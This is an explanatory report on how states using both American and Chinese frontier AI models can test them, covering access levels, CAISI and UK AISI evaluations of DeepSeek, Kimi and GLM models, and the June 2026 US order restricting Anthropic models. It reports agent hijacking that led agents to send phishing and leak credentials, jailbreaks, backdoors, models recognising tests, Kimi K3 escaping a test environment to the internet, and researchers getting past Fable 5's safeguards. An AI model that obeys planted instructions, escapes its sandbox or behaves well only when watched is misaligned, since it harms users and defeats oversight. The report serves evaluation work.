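# Testing American and Chinese frontier AI models in countries that use both

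## Countries that use both, and how a frontier model is tested

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and governments elsewhere rent or download them. A government that wants a frontier model to answer tax questions or look for security flaws in its networks has good reason to test it first. How well it can test the model depends on what the developer, and sometimes the developer's government, allows.

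A hedging state is a country that keeps ties with both the United States and China and uses technology from both. The term comes from the study of alliances, where the political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee describes hedging as a search for insurance in which a state signals that it takes no side, spreads its partnerships widely and keeps a fallback. Kuik counts Thailand, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among the American allies that hedge. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, applies the idea to AI. Adopting one bloc's standards and suppliers is expensive and hard to undo, so a state that cannot tell which bloc will prevail benefits from delaying the choice. Kazakhstan went further and joined both the American-led and the Chinese-led AI groupings in the summer of 2026, as Chan and Tang (2026) reported in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*.

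*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses "AI middle power" only for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still has some influence over how companies deploy models there. An AI middle power is not necessarily hedging, because it may buy models from only one side.

### Why governments use both

The best American models are still ahead of the best Chinese ones, but China leads in open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 93 days behind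 the frontier, where Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic led. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The most capable model a government can keep on its own machines is therefore Chinese, though it can rent a more capable American one.

The lag also varies with the task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for hacking and network defence, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A three-month lag hardly matters for summarising letters, but half a year may matter a good deal to an agency trying to find the flaws in a power grid's software before an attacker does. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, call the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium", and argue that its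 size should help decide a middle power's strategy.

The price advantage of Chinese models has shrunk. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though the two scored equally on the same index. By October, Moonshot was charging $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as that of another American model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Kimi K3.1 Pro also produced 150 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*), against a median of 87 million for comparable models, so using it costs more than the list price suggests. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong,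 Babic and Ilovski, 2026) calls Chinese models considerably cheaper, but that is true only for some pairs of models.

A ministry can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, adapt it to a local language and keep its data at home. No foreign government can cut off its access, as Washington briefly did to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) therefore recommends open-weight models as a fallback for when access to proprietary ones fails. Chinese models already made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Developers have also built more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures don't show how many governments rely on American or Chinese models, because a student's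 download counts the same as a ministry's.

A country that has a model's weights must also pay for the hardware to run it. An earlier Kimi model already had about a trillion weights, which take up roughly a terabyte of memory at one byte each, and the chips that hold them may well be American. According to Wong and colleagues, Malaysia's former trade minister said that neutrality includes buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei.

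### What a safety evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it refuses to do or how it behaves. Dangerous capability tests measure whether a model could help someone break into a computer system or make a biological weapon. In these tests, testers try to find the most the model can do, and they call the effort to bring out its full ability elicitation. A poor score proves little by itself, because better prompts, better tools or more computing time might have raised it. When elicitation falls short, the test misses a capability that the model has. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this a false negative in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

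Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get harmful help from a model despite its training to refuse, the filters around it and any monitoring. A refusal is a good result in these tests, but it makes the model's capability harder to measure. If testers cannot tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to do a task, they have measured neither its safeguards nor its capability.

Other tests look for unwanted behaviour that no user asked for, such as deceiving the user or leaking private data. A model may recognise such a test, so its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

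Foreign testers pay the least attention to a model's reliability in local languages and uses, so this is what a country that uses both American and Chinese models has the most reason to test itself. A model that answers tax law questions well in English may invent rules when asked in Kazakh. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends balancing standard tests, which allow comparison across countries, with tests fitted to local languages, norms and uses.

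These tests cover the model, but a government mostly deploys products, which also include hidden instructions that set the model's task, a search tool, filters, and permission to send messages or change records. If a welfare office built an assistant for people claiming benefits, a clean result on biological weapons would not show the office whether the assistant quotes the right payment, or whether one claimant can trick it into showing another's file. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the software around a model can greatly change its performance while the model itself stays the same. The OECD roadmap therefore assigns different tests to the developer of a model and to the organisation that deploys it.

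Testing a closed model is hard to separate from testing a product, because outsiders can use the model only through a service that the developer controls, with the developer's instructions and filters in place. Someone who downloads a model's weights tests the model alone and has to supply their own instructions and filters. Results for Kimi on Moonshot's own service may therefore not hold for the same model on a ministry's server.

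### Levels of access

With public hosted access, which any paying customer has, the tester sends text to the developer's computers and reads the reply. Filters may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave the sample too small for firm statistics. This access is still enough for most questions about local languages.

When a developer gives testers hosted access with safeguards switched off, it disables the filters or supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model that was never trained to refuse. Testers who can also read the model's written reasoning can more easily tell whether it refused a task or was unable to do it.

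Both arrangements give the tester "black-box" access, meaning the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out, so rare dangerous answers are easy to miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries. A tester who sends the prompt 300 times has a 97 percent chance of never seeing that answer, and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. "Grey-box" access, which opens some of the model's internals, can include the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular answer gives the chance of that answer without repeated tries. The tester must still think of the right prompt, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

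Pre-release access can come at any depth, and it is valuable because a bad result can still delay or change the release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, a tester can run existing tests and catch obvious faults, but can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones. The drawback of a longer window is that the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the tester saw.

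Fine-tuning means training the model further on data the tester chooses. It can reveal abilities that the model's refusals hide, which gives a better estimate of the worst case. It is almost essential for testing open-weight models, because any user can fine-tune them too.

With full weights, a tester can watch the signals inside the model as it works, alter them and see what changes. Such attacks have exposed dangerous capabilities that questioning from outside missed. A developer can grant much of this "white-box" access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers. That may be as good as having the file for a safety researcher, but not for a hedging state, because the developer can end remote access but cannot recall a download. A downloaded file also stays the same, so another tester can repeat the experiment years later.

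Testers can learn things from developer documents that they can't learn from the weights, such as what the training data contained and what the company's own tests found. Developers may disclose little of this. OpenAI once assured METR, an American evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but such an assurance is less informative than the results themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats documents as a separate kind of access, outside the scale from black box to white box, and a tester can have full access to a model without receiving any documents.

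| Access | Questions it can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public hosted access | Is the service reliable in the local language? Does it refuse plainly harmful requests? | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Hosted access, safeguards off | How much dangerous help can the model give? How much do the filters stop? | Rare behaviour and hidden triggers |
| Pre-release access | Should the developer delay or change the release? | Whether the public gets the same version |
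| Fine-tuning | Can further training bring out hidden abilities or remove refusals? | Which internal processes produce the behaviour |
| Full weights | What happens inside the model? Do results repeat on the identical file? | What the developer trained it on |
| Developer documents | What went into training? What did internal tests find? | Whether the documents are accurate and complete |

In practice, *Frontier AI Auditing* observes, outsiders often get only black-box access, and anything deeper remains rare and at the developer's discretion.

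### Closed American models and open Chinese ones

That discretion matters far more for American models, because the strongest of them are closed. Luong says American companies compete through huge training runs and private data, and keep their weights secret to protect the investment. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, with state support, and gain users and improvements in return. Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or is making the best of a chip shortage.

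The pattern has exceptions. Amazon Ergo is American and open-weight. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only as a hosted service for its first twelve days. Developers also seldom publish their training data, so "open" usually means little more than that the weights are available.

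Still, a tester in Kuala Lumpur with enough hardware can inspect and modify Kimi K3.1 Pro without asking anyone, subject to its licence. With Claude Fable 5.2, the same tester starts with a customer's access and needs Anthropic's consent for anything deeper. This skews any comparison. If fine-tuning reveals a dangerous ability in the Chinese model, the American one may have it too, but the tester could not check. The more open model can come out worse because it was easier to examine. Testing both only through public hosted access would be fairer, but testers would lose most of what they could learn from the weights.

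A hedging state that wants to test both American and Chinese models therefore needs four things. It needs access terms that settle who may test a closed model, how deeply and for how long, and that still hold if the developer's government changes its mind. It needs weights that it may lawfully keep and has the machines to run. It needs evaluation interoperability, so that other testers can repeat its results, compare them with their own and accept them. Eleven jurisdictions have followed Britain and the United States in setting up testing institutes, and few small states could redo all that work alone. Finally, it needs some assurance against backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has deliberately hidden in a model and that appear only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. Questioning a model from outside does not reliably reveal backdoors, and even a state that holds the weights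 has to know what to look for.

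## American and British tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

The American and British governments have tested Chinese models without relying on the companies that built them. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has done most of this work. It is a small unit within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It usually downloads a Chinese model's weights, runs the model on its own cloud servers and gives it the same tasks as American models. UK AISI also tests Chinese models, and in July 2026 the two tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it published these tests under its old name.

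A country that uses both American and Chinese models can read the results for free, but it has to decide how far to trust them, because one institute belongs to the United States, which is China's rival, and the other to Britain, a close American ally.

### DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally instead of using the company's online service. The results therefore apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's app.

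The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

For a ministry, the results on agent hijacking probably matter more. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account, to carry out a task. CAISI defines hijacking as planting malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, to divert it from its user's task. It found that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Anyone acting on this ratio would need the underlying rates, because it could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or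 60 percent against 5 percent.

CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's training to refuse. With one common technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This matters to a government that wants to offer a chatbot to the public, but it is less useful as a measure of what criminals can do with the model, since they can fine-tune it to stop it refusing.

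Ten months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model of June 2026. CAISI then used an automated system to search for stronger attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. The weakness CAISI found in 2025 was therefore specific to particular DeepSeek models, and a government should not assume that every Chinese model, or a later DeepSeek model, shares it.

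The last group of tests in 2025 concerned political content. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In a follow-up test in November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Nobody can infer from these results how the model answers in Malay or Kazakh.

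### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the "eight months"

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and, in results published on May 1, estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The table shows the percentage of each benchmark that the models solved, and a combined score in the last row.

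| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
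| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The combined score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If a group of students answers a set of questions, their answers can be used to estimate two things at once, namely how able each student is and how hard each question is. A student who solves questions that most others miss gets a high estimate. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

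p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

When a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 percent. The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a given lead in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. A 200-point lead multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about 3.16.

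Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 199 points, which multiplies the odds of success on a task by about 3.16. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of success, Opus 4.6 has about a 76 percent chance. The same lead raises a 10 percent chance to only about 26 percent, and a 90 percent chance to about 97 percent. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14 and raises a 50 percent chance to 93 percent.

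These predictions hold only if one number can describe a model's ability, which the table shows is only roughly true. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, although Opus 4.6's 199-point lead implies that it should do better on every benchmark. V4 Pro did much worse on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five subject areas, so the combined score averages areas where the models are nearly equal with areas where they are far apart. A government that wants help with statistics could reasonably ignore the eight-month gap, while one that wants an agent to maintain its software should probably expect a larger gap than the average suggests.

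CAISI converts the gap in scores into months by finding the American model with a similar score and counting back to its release date. The lag therefore depends on how fast American companies were improving as well as on the Chinese model. If American progress slowed, the same gap in points would translate into a longer lag.

The British results partly check the American ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on 70 short hacking tasks. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. Both institutes found that GLM-5.2's nearest match on short hacking tasks was Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Barry found a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The figures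 of "eight months" in one report and "four to seven" in another therefore do not contradict each other, because they cover different skills and different models.

### Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model as a service and a few days before it was due to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests, citing how Kimi K3 was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, with a wider margin of error than for the other models.

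That benchmark was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to write the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones achieved across all the tasks. The milestones range from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses.

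Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20, or 49 percent. That difference is too large to be luck. If the 41 tasks are a fair sample of such flaws, zero successes would be unlikely if Kimi K3's true success rate were above about 9 percent.

The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* pointed out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so these averages don't measure the share of the work done.

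Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. One American model had done so in six of ten, and another in seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for one success in ten runs from 0.3 to 44.5 percent, which overlaps with the interval for six in ten, 26 to 88 percent. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would succeed at most once in about 15 percent of such experiments.

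The single success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, which matters because anyone would soon be able to download the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

The institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards (filters and monitors, but not trained refusals) disabled, so that fewer refusals would interfere with measuring ability. This wasn't necessary for Kimi K3 because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

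This is the right design for estimating the most that an attacker could gain from a model, but it is less suited to a buyer. A network defender in Jakarta who pays for an American model gets the public version with the filters on, which may refuse to write the attack code needed for testing. For that defender, the American model's advantage over the Chinese one could be smaller than the gap between 28.5 steps and 17, or the Chinese model could even be more useful.

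### Whether the tests are fair

Some of CAISI's tests are private, so outsiders cannot check them. CAISI has a good reason to keep them private, because a developer can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on public questions and answers. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it did not pick them because the Chinese model did badly on them. The lack of outside checks still matters somewhat, because nearly all of V4 Pro's deficit against Opus 4.6 comes from three of the nine benchmarks, and two of those, PortBench and the abstract puzzles, are not public. For the third, the set of hacking puzzles, CAISI ran only some of the tasks on V4 Pro and estimated the overall figure with its statistical model.

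In the table, DeepSeek's V4 Pro fell from 74 percent on the public software benchmark to 44 percent on PortBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell by a similar amount, from 73 to 41 percent, so PortBench may simply be harder for models of that strength. V4 Pro's drop is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on the public benchmark.

The cost comparisons depend heavily on the choice of American model. In 2025 CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, because one American model did similar work for 35 percent less. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported this as DeepSeek costing 35 percent more, but the correct figure is 54 percent. For V4 Pro, CAISI explained that it had excluded American models that were significantly weaker on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five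 of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both could always solve, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Opus 4.5 was a frontier model that had once been equally good at hacking, whereas CAISI compared V4 Pro with the cheapest American alternative. Both comparisons are legitimate, but CAISI's is closer to what a finance ministry would want to know. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips and staff that a state needs to run the weights itself.

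Under-elicitation is a more serious problem because it can change the result without leaving any sign in the final score. UK AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to adapt its set-up to them. As precautions, CAISI's published method used the developers' recommended settings, gave models the same agent software and computing limits, and repeated a science test to check that CAISI could match the developer's own score. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also used Z.ai's custom prompt in mathematics, because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

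Even a careful tester can get a badly wrong result, as Japan's AI Safety Institute showed in October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), the institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and got an average of 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for the older GLM-5.2. The institute found in the logs that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that grades its work. It then changed three settings in the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model. All three affected how the software handled the model's reasoning, such as whether it sent earlier reasoning back to the model at each new step. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, and it reached the highest level of attack on eight tasks.

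A science quiz would not have revealed this fault, because answering multiple-choice questions requires no tools. CAISI's check on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 was therefore weaker than it looks for the agent tests, where the Chinese models lagged most. However, CAISI lists preserving the model's reasoning among its settings for GLM-5.2, and the model's ExploitBench result of 21.4 percent is almost the same as the 21.0 percent that the Japanese institute got in a separate run after repairing its software. For GLM-5.3, CAISI reported about 9.8 points, the Japanese institute 8.34 and Z.ai itself about 8.70. CAISI's higher figure was to be expected, because it counted the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one.

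CAISI did not test any model whose trained refusals had been removed, and it says its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and has an interest in that comparison. However, GLM-5.3's weights are public, so a government that doubts the results can repeat at least the tests on GLM-5.3.

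### The Commerce Secretary's conclusion

The political objection is to the claims made about the measurements. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them proof that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support a much narrower claim, that three DeepSeek models were weaker and easier to misuse than four American ones. If relying on foreign AI were dangerous in general, it would also be dangerous for Malaysia or Kazakhstan to rely on American models.

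CAISI was more careful than its minister. In its 2025 report, it wrote that including a model was neither an endorsement nor a claim of general superiority, and it warned that its measurements had known limitations. Its later reports also include results favorable to Chinese developers. CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its nearest American rival on most tasks and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried. The agency would probably not have published these results if it were inventing numbers to help American companies. The British and Japanese results broadly agree with CAISI's, although both countries are American allies and no Chinese institute has confirmed the findings.

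Politics more plausibly affects what CAISI chooses to test and publish. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its current mandate is to assess American and "adversary" systems, look for foreign influence and backdoors in the adversary systems, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. Its test of political content measures agreement with the Chinese Communist Party but not with the American government. A country that has a dispute with Washington might want to test for both.

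Priorities can also change abruptly. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship, although studying it was one of the agency's tasks under the President's AI Action Plan. He also asked about reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. The White House had removed one CAISI director in April after four days, and his successor resigned in July. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

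ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, quotes critics who fear that the White House could alter or mute the findings. Others argued that closeness to the President might bring more money to the centre, whose $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The story overstates its case when it reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, because NIST lists the GLM-5.3 assessment from September and a newer draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. But a hedging state cannot count on the next Chinese model getting a public report, or on that report covering the risks it cares about.

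### What another state can reuse

Most of the method is public, including ExploitBench, the hacking puzzles and Inspect, the testing software from UK AISI that CAISI uses. CAISI's newer hijacking test is private, but its earlier work used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. CAISI also publishes its computing limits, model settings and the formula for its combined score. A state could copy the public parts and start by reproducing a published result, such as GLM-5.2's 21 percent on ExploitBench. If it got 3 percent, it would know to look for a fault in its own software before drawing conclusions about the model.

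The Japanese institute estimated usage fees of $679 and a running time of about 74 hours for all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3. Hosting the weights privately, as CAISI did on several of Nvidia's most powerful types of chip, costs far more. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form, which stores each weight with less precision, because Z.ai seemed to serve the model to its customers that way. A ministry that compresses the model further to run it on cheaper machines would have to test it again.

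The results are reusable as long as the state runs the same weights with similar settings, which may not be long. On October 2, 2026, the Japanese institute reported, based on GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By October 30 it had published the much higher score for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. A small institute would do better to keep a short set of tests ready for each new release than to commission a large study once a year.

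It would have to do some work from scratch, because none of these reports covers hijacking attempts in Malay-language email, answers to political questions in Kazakh or mistakes about local benefit rules. Such tests would also be hard to add to CAISI's combined score, because placing a new result on the same scale requires running some of the same tasks and knowing CAISI's estimates of their difficulty. Anyone who repeats the hacking tests also needs machines isolated from outside networks. Khanna's letter cites a researcher's finding that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment in August and reached the open internet.

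The American half of the comparison is harder to repeat, because the scores for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview come from versions with the system-level safeguards switched off. A hedging state would need permission from OpenAI, Anthropic and the American government to use those versions.

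## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Anyone testing a closed American model abroad runs the same risk, because the US government can end their access.

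Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few members of Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic had started Glasswing in April with an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

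### From the shutdown to the return

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an individual licence "until further notice" before any foreigner could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so Americans also lost access to the two models. Anthropic's other models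 stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the partners' foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

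DW reported that Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to measures that included looking for security risks and addressing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on access for Glasswing's international members. Foreigners therefore first got back the version with the strictest filters, though Mythos 5 is more useful for measuring what the model can do.

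Someone who began testing Fable 5 on its release day and planned for the European code's 20 business days would have lost 12 of them to the 18-day interruption.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a BIS regulation that lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used its power over emerging technologies (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*,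 Miami Herald, 2026).

The order is lawful only if giving a foreigner access to a hosted model counts as an export. Mayer Brown doubts that it does. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

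Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to laboriously reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form a computer runs. Engineers can do that, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States exempt object code. The order's worldwide scope is also hard to derive from a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

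These objections are stronger for an ordinary customer than for a tester who wants deep access. A customer who queries a hosted model never sees its weights, but the Harvard essay acknowledges that anyone who receives the weights is probably receiving controlled technology. The more of a closed model a developer agrees to give a foreign government, the stronger Washington's legal case for blocking the transfer.

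On June 18, four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act prescribes for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. No other department had to agree, so a foreign government with friends at the State Department could not have counted on them to stop the order.

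### The administration's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic said the immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI was the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* recounts that others blamed the ban on Anthropic's sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

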